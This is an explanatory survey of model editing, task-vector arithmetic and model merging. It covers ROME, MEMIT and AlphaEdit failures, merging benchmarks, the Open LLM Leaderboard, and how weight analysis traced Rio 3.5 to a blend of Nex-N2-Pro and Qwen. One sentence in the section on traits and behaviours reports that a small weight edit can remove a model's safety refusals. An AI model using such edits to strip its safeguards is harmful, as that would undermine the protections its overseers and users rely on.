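Most of these success rates come from tests that are easy for the edited model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions, then scored them by the usual standard for question answering. Six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Two of the six, which store new facts in added modules, pulled the average down with very low scores. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

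To find the cause, they changed the old test one feature at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. The old test fed the model the correct words of the answer as it generated and stopped it at the correct length. Each row in the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Old test | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Prompt includes a task instruction | 93.0% | 90.7% |
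| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Edited model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The biggest drop came from letting the model finish its answer on its own. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. The edit had in some sense stored the right answer, but had also damaged the model's ability to give it normally.

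Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edits store a fact or merely tie a name to a word. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, a model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Llama 3 8B models edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6% of ordinary prompts in one dataset and to 73.1% of negated ones. Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods they tried collapse on all four datasets, but their results were less uniform. On one dataset, AlphaEdit models gave the new answer to only 4.2% of negated prompts. Some of the errors may also reflect a general weakness with negation.

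In the other test, whose results are harder to explain away, the edited model was given a statement of the edited fact and asked whether it was true. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but called the matching statement true only 37.3% of the time. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%.

Editing a fact also tends not to update the facts that follow from it. If an edit makes a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, the model should also say that the tower is in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for such consequences, and found that the leading methods often missed them. Stating the new fact in the prompt did best. Newer methods still struggle. In a test of 100 single edits in *SUIT* (2025), AlphaEdit got 21% of logically implied facts right and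 MEMIT got 19%. On two tests of combining the edited fact with another one, AlphaEdit scored 48% and 0%.

### What happens after many edits

Early work found that even one edit could break a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that some single ROME edits made each of the three models it tested collapse. When Yang and colleagues used a corrected version of ROME, single edits had only minor side effects. But after 1,000 edits applied one after another, models edited with ROME answered 0.1% of the edited questions correctly, and those edited with MEMIT at most 0.2%. Models edited with a form of fine-tuning answered 23–53% correctly, but the edits also ruined most of their answers to unrelated questions.

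These results don't necessarily contradict AlphaEdit's 98.9% after 2,000 edits, because the measures are different. CounterFact only measures which of two answers the model gives a higher probability, and a badly damaged model can still pass that test. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B edited with AlphaEdit and Mistral-7B edited with MEMIT both fell to chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, after 1,000 edits, while edit success stayed at 100%. Anand estimated the statistics behind the formulas from 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made the edits cruder.

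MEMIT did better on Qwen2.5-7B, where MMLU fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%. But when Anand gave the edited model a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each question, its accuracy on unedited facts dropped from 59.2% to 45.4%. In a separate test, random weight changes of a similar size barely harmed its judgement of evidence. An edited model can therefore pass ordinary ability tests and still be worse than before at deciding which source to believe.

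*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) is the most direct check on AlphaEdit. It reproduced the method's success rates on the original models and on Qwen2.5-3B. AlphaEdit failed on two newer designs, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where success stayed below 50%. On four models where 2,000 edits had worked well, success fell to 48–49% at 5,000 edits, which is about chance. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J's success rate was back at 97.8%, which is odd for a method that has run out of free directions. The paper leaves open whether the recovery is real, and a fault in the 5,000-edit runs would also explain the pattern.

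The ability tests give more consistent evidence of damage. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by the 10,000th edit. Its score on a test of whether to refuse or answer requests also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

Methods that hold up better under repeated edits usually lose some of the appeal of direct editing because they add training or retrieval. *EtCon* (2025) averaged 51.5% on one realistic sequential test, compared with 12.5% for the next-best method, but it trains the model further after making the edits. *UniEdit* (2025) found that methods that look up stored facts when needed held up best under repeated edits. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) also uses retrieval.

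### Subtracting a behaviour

Task subtraction starts from a behaviour instead of a fact. It is task arithmetic with a minus sign, where τ comes from a fine-tune that shows more of the unwanted behaviour:

θ = θ₀ − λτ

Ilharco and colleagues included several alternatives in their toxicity experiment. They classified 1,000 outputs from each version of GPT-2 Large and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text, meaning how badly it predicts ordinary writing.

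| Version | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

Subtracting the task vector reduced toxicity more than training on polite comments did, and it raised perplexity less. A low toxicity score means little on its own, since the model in the last row had one but could no longer write at all. A random vector of the same size as the task vector changed neither score, so the effect depended on the task vector's direction.

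The same method can weaken a skill. For the largest CLIP model, subtracting task vectors lowered average accuracy on eight image tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much, so that drop probably came from changing the weights at all.

Making a model forget a task more completely also lowers its accuracy on other tasks more. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) subtracted task vectors from a different image model. At λ = 0.5, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the unwanted task and 1.7 points on ImageNet. At λ = 1, the losses were 35.2 and 6.7 points. Beyond that, accuracy on the unwanted task and the controls declined together, and removing the last eight points on the unwanted task lowered accuracy on one control by 25 points.

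### Removed or only hidden?

None of these scores shows that an ability is gone, because a model that has lost a skill and one that merely no longer displays it can give the same answers on a test. Anyone with the task vector can reverse the subtraction by adding λτ back, which recovers the original weights exactly. Someone without the vector could fine-tune the model briefly. If the skill returned much faster than a new model could learn it, most of it had probably survived.

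A stricter test of unlearning is how closely the edited model matches one retrained without the unwanted data. *Unmerge* (2026) uses this test. Its method uses the inputs that the model should forget to learn which vector to subtract from the weights, so it doesn't need a separate fine-tune on them. A close match would be better evidence of removal than a low test score, but few people can afford to retrain a large language model for the comparison.

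There is some evidence that edited models retain the original facts. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Xie and colleagues in which carefully written prompts made edited models return to their original answers. The true-or-false results also suggest this, since a model that had replaced a fact should not usually label the new version false.

### Traits and other behaviours

Researchers have used the same arithmetic to adjust a model's personality. *Personality Vector* (2025) takes the task vector of a model fine-tuned to express a trait, then adds it to another model to strengthen the trait or subtracts it to weaken the trait. It combines several traits using TIES and DARE. Researchers have also found that a small weight edit can remove a model's safety refusals with limited loss of other ability.

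The main alternative is activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. A user can turn steering on or off for each prompt, whereas a weight edit is saved in the checkpoint and included in every copy of it.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were common and often lopsided. For example, strengthening behaviour A might strengthen B, while strengthening B weakened A. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of these effects. The paper didn't measure weight edits, but its results are a reason for caution about them. Two task vectors at right angles may look independent but still affect each other's behaviours once the network has processed them.

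### Switching is easier than adding

Direct edits seem better at switching between behaviours a model already has than at adding knowledge or skill. A model that can write toxic text can also write polite text, so an edit only has to change how often it does each. A new fact has to affect every answer that depends on it, but an edit to a few matrices doesn't build those connections, and a new skill would need many more of them.

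The evidence comparing edits to behaviour with edits to facts is suggestive but uneven. Ilharco and colleagues changed one behaviour in GPT-2, while the worst results for facts come from models that had received at least 1,000 separate edits. It would be fairer to make one change of each kind to the same model, then test both with unfamiliar prompts and check for the same side effects. Adding a task vector can give a model a skill it lacked, but only one that another model already has. A stronger test would be to see whether weight arithmetic can produce an ability that none of the source models had.

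## How much capability does merging add?

Merging a dozen unrelated fine-tunes typically adds about one point to a model's average score on general tests. Merging models with complementary skills can add far more on tasks that need both, but so far these gains seem to come from combining skills the models already had. The size of a gain also depends heavily on the baseline.

### Choosing a yardstick

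Researchers use at least five comparisons:

- The base model. A merge that beats it has kept something useful from the fine-tuning.
- The average parent. This is a low bar when many of the parents are worse than the base model.
- The best parent overall, meaning the one with the highest average score. If a merge falls short of this parent, somebody who wants general ability should just download the parent.
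- The best parent on each task. This is harder to beat because a different specialist can set the standard each time.
- One model trained on all the parents' data together. This comparison measures what merging loses relative to ordinary training, but outsiders rarely have the data.

The same merge can pass some of these and fail others. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged twelve public fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the result's accuracy over 16 benchmarks. The merge scored about 58.5%. (The differences below come from unrounded scores.)

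| Compared with | Score to beat | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Average parent | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| Base model | 56.9% | +1.6 |
| Best parent overall | 59.0% | −0.6 |
| Best parent on each task | at least 59.0% | −0.6 or worse |

The last row needs no extra data, because choosing the best parent separately for each task can only raise the average. Hitit and colleagues didn't train a joint model, so the fifth comparison is missing.

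### Merging whatever is available

That merge was part of a larger experiment by Hitit and colleagues, who took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, and collected twelve fine-tunes of each from Hugging Face. Nobody had designed the fine-tunes to work together. They include an Italian model and one that judges offers from the television programme *Shark Tank*. For each base model, the researchers merged random sets of two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tunes, with 15 sets of each size, as well as all twelve together.

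Three of the methods have not been described yet. Model Stock moves the base model's weights towards the average of the fine-tuned models, and moves them less the more those models differ. TSV-Merge and Iso-C adjust the main directions of change in each weight matrix before adding them to the base model. The table gives the average gain over the base model, in percentage points.

| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 12 models |
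|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −5.36 |

Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their own base model, so a one-point gain from merging them is small but meaningful. A sixth method, Subspace Boosting, strengthens the weaker directions of a merged change. Adding it to task arithmetic gave about the same gain with twelve models but lowered the score by 4.5 points with two.

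Hitit and colleagues conclude that task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, is the only reliable one. But their version divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of vectors, which with their settings gives the plain average. Without this division, accuracy fell quickly as they increased the scaling factor. The study is therefore good evidence for averaging but doesn't support adding a dozen task vectors at full strength.

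Hitit and colleagues think averaging works because the task vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. The average of twelve such vectors of equal length is only 29% as long as each one, so the merged model stays close to the base model and there is little risk of damage. TIES discards small and conflicting changes, and the large ones that remain shrink less when averaged. Hitit and colleagues had to scale TIES merges down to a tenth to avoid damage, which also left little room for improvement.

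They also report that merges beat the best parent for three of the four base models, but their tables don't support this. For all four base models, some fine-tunes score higher than the one they treat as the best. For Qwen3 4B, that fine-tune scores 54.5%, below the base model's 55.3%, yet they also report that a quarter of the fine-tunes beat the base model. The negative result for Llama 3.1 8B still holds, because comparing against a stronger parent would only widen the gap.

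These benchmarks mostly measure general knowledge and reasoning in English, so they wouldn't show whether a merge had lost ability in Italian. In a smaller test with Qwen3 models, Hitit and colleagues merged three mathematics fine-tunes with three medical ones. The combined merge did about as well in each field as a merge of that field's three models alone. This suggests that adding a second, clearly separate field reduces performance only slightly, although the test didn't compare the merge with the individual fine-tunes.

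### Merging trained specialists

In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each specialist model's ability survives merging. They fine-tuned each of eight Llama 3 and Gemma 2 base models separately for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, which produced 40 specialists. They then merged the five specialists from each base model using eight methods, and divided each merged model's score on a task by the score of the specialist for that task. A value of 100% means the merged model matched the specialists on average.

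The last column of the table shows the best method that didn't train anything during the merge. This method keeps only the largest changes in each task vector and averages them where they overlap.

| Base model | Plain average | Task arithmetic | Largest changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.0% | 72.9% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 94.4% | 93.9% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 84.8% | 90.6% |
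| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.6% | 90.0% | 95.2% |
| Average of all eight bases | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.1% |

These percentages are easy to misread because they include what the base model could already do. If a base model scores 60 on a task, its specialist 80 and the merge 70, the merge has kept 87.5% of the specialist's score but only half of what fine-tuning added. The base model alone would have scored 75% on this measure. Instruction-tuned models probably look so good in the table partly because they could already do much of the work before any task-specific fine-tuning.

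The claim by He and colleagues that larger models merge better holds for the models without instruction tuning. But every method kept less of the specialists' performance with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct than with its 3B counterpart. The larger mathematics specialists had extra reinforcement learning, which may have made them harder to match.

Joint training generally did better than merging on the five target skills when the skills didn't conflict and the data were well balanced. Merged models did better on unrelated tests, such as translation and reading comprehension, because they stayed closer to the base model. Even so, they kept an average of only 86–92% of the base model's scores on those tests, depending on the method.

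This matches an earlier study, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024), which ran 384 merges of Google's PaLM-2 models, with 1 to 64 billion weights and up to eight specialists at a time. With ordinary 8-billion-weight models, going from two specialists to eight cut the merge's score from 66% to 39% of the specialists' scores. With instruction-tuned models of the same size, it fell only from 91% to 86%. At 64 billion weights, the four merging methods performed about equally well.

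The study's most encouraging result was that merges of more than six large, instruction-tuned specialists beat a model trained on all the specialists' tasks together when tested on kinds of task that none of the specialists had trained on. On the specialists' own tasks, the merges usually did worse than the specialists. The tasks, which included sentiment analysis and spotting paraphrases, were simple by current standards. PaLM-2's weights are private, so nobody outside Google can repeat the experiment.

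### A formula for adding more models

Researchers have also tried to predict the return from each additional model. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, made 10,866 merges from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They trained nine specialists for each size, in five fields of mathematics, three sciences and programming. The average loss of a merge closely followed

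E[L] = L\* + B/N^β + A₀/[N^γ·(k + b)]

Here N is the model's number of weights, k is the number of specialists merged, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms give a floor that falls as models get larger. The last term is the excess above that floor, which shrinks as k grows. If b is zero, adding a second specialist removes half of the excess left by one specialist, while adding a ninth removes a seventy-second of that original excess. In the measurements, five specialists gave 85% of the improvement that nine gave, and six gave 90%.

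The theory behind the formula explains why the returns fall so quickly. Averaging k task vectors brings their average closer to the mean of the whole pool, and the remaining spread shrinks in proportion to 1/k. With H for the curvature of the loss and Σ for the spread of the task vectors, this gives

E[L] ≈ floor + Tr(HΣ)/(2k)

Merging an infinite number of specialists would only produce the base model plus the pool's mean task vector, and the loss of that model is the floor. Adding more specialists therefore mostly removes noise rather than adding up their skills.

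These curves start from a single specialist chosen at random and scored across all nine subjects, so the formula measures improvement over the average parent. The conditions were also favourable. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written the solutions in the training data, so the specialists probably learned many of the same things, which averaging would preserve. Wang and colleagues found the same shape with other base models and a more varied pool of 16 subjects, but they don't claim that benchmark scores follow the formula. With Llama models, task scores rose until about three specialists had been merged and then flattened.

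### Searching for a better recipe

The strongest case for merging is still the Japanese mathematics model from Akiba and colleagues. Its recipe had six numbers, two for each parent. One set how heavily the parent counted, and the other set how much of its task vector to keep. They searched for good values with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that works like this:

1. Start with a cloud of possible recipes, centred on 0.5 for every number.
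2. Draw nine recipes at random from the cloud, make the merges, and score each one on the 1,069 practice problems.
3. Move the centre of the cloud towards the best recipes, and stretch it in the directions where good recipes lie.
4. Repeat until 1,000 merges have a score, then keep the best one.

The search gave the three parents similar weights that added up to nearly 2, so it amplified their changes instead of averaging them. The opposite worked for Hitit and colleagues, who merged fine-tunes with no common purpose and had no practice problems to guide them.

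| Model | Japanese mathematics test |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| Mathematics parent, WizardMath | 18.4% |
| Mathematics parent, Abel | 30.0% |
| Best result from fine-tuning a parent on the practice problems | 43.2% |
| Merge with a searched recipe | 52.0% |
| Merge with a searched recipe and searched layer order | 55.2% |

The searched merge was about level with GPT-3.5, which scored 50.4%. The fine-tuning comparison matters because it used the same 1,069 problems. With so few examples, the parent models' existing skills were more useful than further training. The last step is less convincing because it needed another 12,800 trials, made the model larger, and added only eight correct answers on a 250-question test.

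The scoring rule partly explains the parents' low scores, and therefore the size of the gain. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the working was in Japanese. WizardMath, the mathematics parent, solves 83.2% of such problems in English. When Akiba and colleagues examined one of their layer-stacked merges, they found that it correctly answered some problems that WizardMath had solved in the wrong language and others that WizardMath had misread.

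The merged model also averaged 70.5% on nine Japanese language tests, compared with 66.1% for the Japanese parent. About half of that increase came from the one mathematics test among the nine, and most of the rest came from two question-answering tests. On one of these two, the mathematics parents were already much better than the Japanese parent, but on the other the merged model scored 77.7% and no parent exceeded 69%.

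The search works best when the parent models are relevant to the task, though a few irrelevant ones do little harm. In a slightly different setup, adding four irrelevant models, such as a German one, lowered the score from 50.0% to 48.4%, and adding eight lowered it to 40.8%. Merging 13-billion-weight parents that scored 13.2% and 8.0% produced a model that scored 31.2%.

The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. Sakana AI (2024), the company behind it, says MergeKit now includes the method. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, lets the search also choose which stretches of weights to combine, instead of using groups fixed by hand. Its algorithm keeps a varied population of models so that it doesn't discard an unusual skill too early.

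### Transferring reasoning between models

Task arithmetic can also transfer a general behavior, such as instruction following, from one fine-tune to another. For example, a developer can subtract a base model's weights from those of its chat version, then add the difference to a copy of the base model that was further trained on another language.

*Reasoning Vectors* (2025) does something similar with reasoning. It starts from two models with the same starting weights and training data. One had finished with supervised fine-tuning, and the other with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. The difference is

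v = θ(GRPO) − θ(supervised)

Adding v to a compatible 1.5-billion-weight model raised its accuracy by 4.9% on GSM8K, 4.3% on the programming test HumanEval and 12.3% on BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These gains are measured against the receiving model, so they don't show whether the new model beats the GRPO model, which matters to anyone who already has that one. The method needs a closely matched pair of checkpoints, because otherwise the subtraction also picks up differences unrelated to reasoning.

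*RCP-Merging* (2025) reports that existing methods often preserve long reasoning poorly when merging a reasoning model with a model specialized in another field. It attributes this to the specialized model's large weight changes, which can overwrite smaller changes that the reasoning depends on. If so, methods that keep the largest changes, such as TIES, would be a poor choice for such merges.

### Making a reasoning model briefer

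A merge can also be valuable without adding any capability. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which makes them slow and expensive to run. Merging a reasoning model with an ordinary one from the same base can shorten the working. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) writes such a merge as

θ = θ₀ + Λ ⊙ δ

where δ is the reasoning model's task vector and Λ contains one multiplier per layer. If every multiplier is 1, the result is the reasoning model, and if every multiplier is 0, it is the base model. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) treats merging as a cheap way to tune reasoning effort between such extremes.

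*Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, describes experiments by Wu and colleagues in which merging shortened answers by up to 55% on average without lowering their quality. In *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models*, averaging two Qwen models with 7 billion weights each shortened answers by 34.6%, and TIES shortened them by 53.0%.

According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models with 1.5 billion weights have trouble acquiring long reasoning through a merge. Models with 14 or 32 billion weights are also difficult, because it is hard to shorten their answers without losing accuracy. The difficulty with these larger models doesn't fit the general pattern that larger models merge more easily.

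More recent results are better. Xia (2026), in *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs*, chose each layer's multiplier by running random tokens through the model. The 7-billion-weight merge scored 90.2% on MATH500, against 84.0% for an earlier merging method. A 1.5-billion-weight merge averaged 47.3%, against 43.3% for another merge, with answers 92.6% shorter than the reasoning parent's. Both accuracy comparisons are with other merges, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost relative to the reasoning parent. The smaller merge has probably stopped doing most of the parent's long reasoning, which it may not have needed on these tests.

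### How developers use merging

Several large developers merge models before release. According to He and colleagues, Meta averaged versions of Llama 3 trained with different settings, much like a model soup, and Cohere built Command A by merging separately trained specialist models. Yadav and colleagues report that Google also used merging to build Gemma 2. Moonshot AI merged long-reasoning and short-reasoning versions of its Kimi k1.5 model, which saved many tokens with little loss of accuracy.

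These companies have the training data, so they could train one model on everything. Merging lets separate teams work at their own pace and use different training methods, such as reinforcement learning for mathematics and preference training for instructions. Hitit and colleagues cite the Command A report as evidence that a merge can retain much of its specialists' performance without surpassing it. Cohere's choice is therefore stronger evidence for the convenience of merging than for any gain in capability. A 2025 paper by He and colleagues still described merging as rare in the main development of language models.

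### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Merging first became widely known through Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which made merging look more powerful than it was. The leaderboard ranked open-weight models by their average score on a fixed set of public tests, and in early 2024 Akiba and colleagues wrote that merged models dominated it.

One reason was that merges are easy to make in large numbers. A hobbyist could produce dozens, submit them all and publicise the best. An experiment called Automerger went further by choosing two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20, merging them with SLERP or with DARE and TIES, and repeating the process with any merged models that did well. Akiba and colleagues predicted that this would produce models that overfit the leaderboard's tests. Automerger's creator accepted that the aim was more to gather data about merging than to make better models.

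Picking the highest-scoring of many merges can raise the score without any improvement in ability. GSM8K, one of the original tests, has 1,319 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 65% will typically score about 1.3 points too high or too low. If these errors were independent, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good models would score about 3.3 points too high. The real effect was probably smaller, since related merges make similar mistakes and the ranking averaged several tests, but it could easily be larger than the one-point gain that Hitit and colleagues found.

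Some parent models had also trained on the test questions or on similar ones, such as those in GSM8K's public training set, and a merge can inherit the benefit. There doesn't seem to be a reliable estimate of how much leaked questions, selection and real improvement each contributed to the merges' lead.

Hugging Face let users hide merges from the ranking, and in June 2024 it replaced the tests with harder ones. New tests remove the advantage of memorising the old questions, but they don't stop people from submitting many models and keeping whichever scores highest by chance. The new questions can also leak, as Ng suspected they had by the time stacked models led the revised leaderboard.

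### A new skill or two old ones?

Akiba and colleagues describe their merge as having emergent capabilities because it solved problems that none of its three parents had solved. This is right in a practical sense, since somebody who needed a model to do mathematics in Japanese could use the merge but not its parents.

But the result doesn't require any skill that the parents lacked. One parent could read and write Japanese, and another could solve 83.2% of similar problems in English. If the merge had kept both skills perfectly, it should have scored around 83%. It scored 52.0%, so the two skills worked together, but with considerable losses. The same is true of the 13-billion-weight merge, whose mathematics parent scored 72.3% in English. A model soup that beats all its parents is a different case, because it is slightly better at a task they could all already do.

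Showing that a merge had a new skill would take a stricter experiment. The questions would have to be new, so that they couldn't have been used in the parents' training or in the search for a merge recipe. The parent models would also need good prompts and as many attempts as the merge. They should also be tested together. In the Japanese case, one parent could translate the problem, the other could solve it, and the first could translate the answer back. If the parents succeed this way, the merge has only put into one set of weights what they could already do together.

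Translation alone may not be enough for some problems. Akiba and colleagues give examples that need both arithmetic and knowledge of Japanese culture, which an English mathematics model might lack even if it understood every word. A fair test would let the Japanese parent supply the missing facts. To pass, the merged model would have to consistently solve problems that the parents working together could not, by a margin too large for luck. Nobody has tried this test on the merges described here.

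## Whose training does a merge reuse, and can it be traced?

A merge reuses the work of everyone who trained its parent models, back to the developer that pretrained their base model. Outsiders can often trace that work because simple merging leaves a regular pattern in the weights. In June 2026, developers in Shanghai used this pattern to identify their own model inside a release from Rio de Janeiro's city government.

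### Who pays for a merge

For a merge of n fine-tunes of one base model, the full cost is

total = P + F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ + M

P is the cost of pretraining the base model, each F is the cost of one fine-tune, and M is the cost of the merge, including any search for a recipe. Different people usually pay these costs. In the Japanese mathematics merge, for example, Akiba and colleagues paid only M, and others had already paid for the pretraining and fine-tuning.

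Twelve fine-tunes of one base can be combined in 4,083 ways, not counting different proportions. All of these merges share one P and twelve F's, so adding up the total above separately for every merge would count the same training many times. As long as good fine-tunes are free to download, each further merge adds only its own M, which is small.

If good fine-tunes stopped appearing, people could keep merging the old ones, but they would soon run out of new skills to combine. The old files would also become less useful as better base models came out, since a task vector generally only works on the base it came from. Somebody would have to spend F again for each skill on each new base.

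Fine-tuners who give their weights away often get little in return except credit, so they could become less willing to publish their next model if people who merge models hide the parent models. The merge formula also leaves out some of the earlier models that a merge depends on. In the scaling experiments by Wang and colleagues, the specialists were trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so merges of those specialists also benefited from the work DeepSeek had put into R1.

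### The Rio 3.5 release

IplanRIO, the city's IT company, had been publishing adapted Chinese models since at least April 2026. In mid-June it released Rio 3.5 Open 397B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion weights for each token. The original model card, the page that describes the model, survives in a third-party copy, Manusagents' *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*. In it, IplanRIO described the model as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B", an Alibaba model, and claimed large gains over that model. It also said it had trained Rio to benefit from SwiReasoning, which switches between written reasoning and reasoning in the model's internal states. IplanRIO thanked the Qwen team and named no other parent model.

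On 14 June, a developer writing for Nex-AGI, an AI laboratory at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, disputed this. 00INDEX wrote in *Rio-3.5-Open-397B ≈ 0.6 x Nex-N2_pro + 0.4 x Qwen* that the released weights were a direct blend of Alibaba's model and Nex-AGI's Nex-N2-Pro. A repost of the complaint, *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026), also claims that Nex-AGI had found no evidence of any training by IplanRIO.

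Part of the evidence came from the model's answers about its own identity. Nex-AGI removed IplanRIO's built-in instruction telling the model that it was Rio, then asked it 120 questions about who it was. *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (AkitaOnRails, 2026), the fullest account of the affair, reports that 95 answers named Nex, 88 named Nex-AGI, and none named Rio. Some answers also repeated Nex-AGI's description of itself as an alliance built with the Shanghai institute.

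This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model can learn another model's name from text the other model generated. IplanRIO could in principle have got these answers by training on Nex-N2-Pro's outputs. That would still have been undisclosed reuse of Nex-AGI's work, but not a merge. Examining the weights can distinguish the two.

### Three models on one line

Let R, N and Q be the weights of Rio, Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen. If Rio is a plain weighted average, then

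R = αN + (1 − α)Q

Subtracting Q from both sides gives

R − Q = α(N − Q)

The difference between Rio and Qwen should therefore point in exactly the same direction as the difference between Nex and Qwen, and be α times as long. This should hold separately in every tensor, meaning every block of weights in the file. The tester estimates α and measures how well the directions match:

α = (R − Q)·(N − Q) / ‖N − Q‖²

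cosine = (R − Q)·(N − Q) / (‖R − Q‖ ‖N − Q‖)

A cosine of 1 means the two changes are parallel, and 0 means they are at right angles. Suppose Nex changed three of Qwen's weights by (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). A merge with α = 0.57 would change them by (0.285, −0.114, 0.057), which gives a cosine of 1. A separate fine-tune might change them by (0.1, 0.3, −0.2), which gives a cosine of −0.15 and a meaningless α of −0.1.

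AkitaOnRails reports the values that Nex-AGI found for different parts of the network:

| Part of the network | Fitted α | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by the router | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | about 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear-attention projections | about 0.586 | 0.984 |

Two unrelated random directions in a tensor with ten million weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.0003, positive or negative. The measured cosines are about 3,000 times larger, in line with Nex-AGI's claim that the match holds to thousands of standard deviations.

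Random directions are a weak comparison, however, because training is not random. Nikolich and colleagues found that fine-tunes on the same data can move the weights in nearly the same direction, so a high cosine alone might only mean that two teams trained on the same material in similar ways. The steady α is harder to explain this way, because a separate training run would normally change some layers more than Nex-AGI's run did and others less. The fitted α varied by only about 0.0016 among the routed experts and stayed between 0.57 and 0.59 in all four groups. Nex-AGI also wrote that other fine-tunes did not fit the same formula, which is a more useful comparison than random directions.

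Nex-AGI called the recipe "exact" on social media, but the announced figure of 0.6 is a rounding of these values. The cosines also leave 1.4–3.2% of the squared change unexplained. Rounding in the stored weights could account for this, since model files usually keep two or three significant digits per weight, but so could a little further training. The results therefore rule out heavy independent training, but not a light adjustment after the merge.

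The test also can't show which model came first. The numbers would be the same if somebody had made Nex-N2-Pro by starting from Qwen's weights and moving them in the same direction as Rio's, but 1.75 times as far. The identity answers make that very unlikely, and IplanRIO soon settled the question.

### One fine-tune at reduced strength

Calling Rio a merge of two models makes it sound more like a combination of skills than it was. Nex-N2-Pro was itself post-trained from the same Qwen model, as the hosting company FriendliAI also notes. The formula can therefore be written as

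R = Q + α(N − Q)

This is task arithmetic with a single task vector. It starts from Qwen and adds 57–59% of the weight change from Nex-AGI's training. In the accounting above, P belongs to Alibaba, the only F to Nex-AGI, and M to IplanRIO.

Public statements about the model's funding were confusing. AkitaOnRails quotes two posts. One says the model was trained in Rio with public funding over the past year, and the other says the team spent no public money and exchanged old training code for GPU credits. Both could be true of different stages of the project, but neither mentions Nex-AGI's spending.

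### The "incorrect upload"

According to AkitaOnRails, IplanRIO changed the model card about an hour after the accusation. The new version, on prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B* page, describes a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen followed by on-policy distillation, in which the model produces its own answers and learns from a stronger model's judgement of them. IplanRIO wrote that it had uploaded the merge instead of the final distilled model, apologised, and promised to upload the right one. It also removed many of the weight files and a benchmark image.

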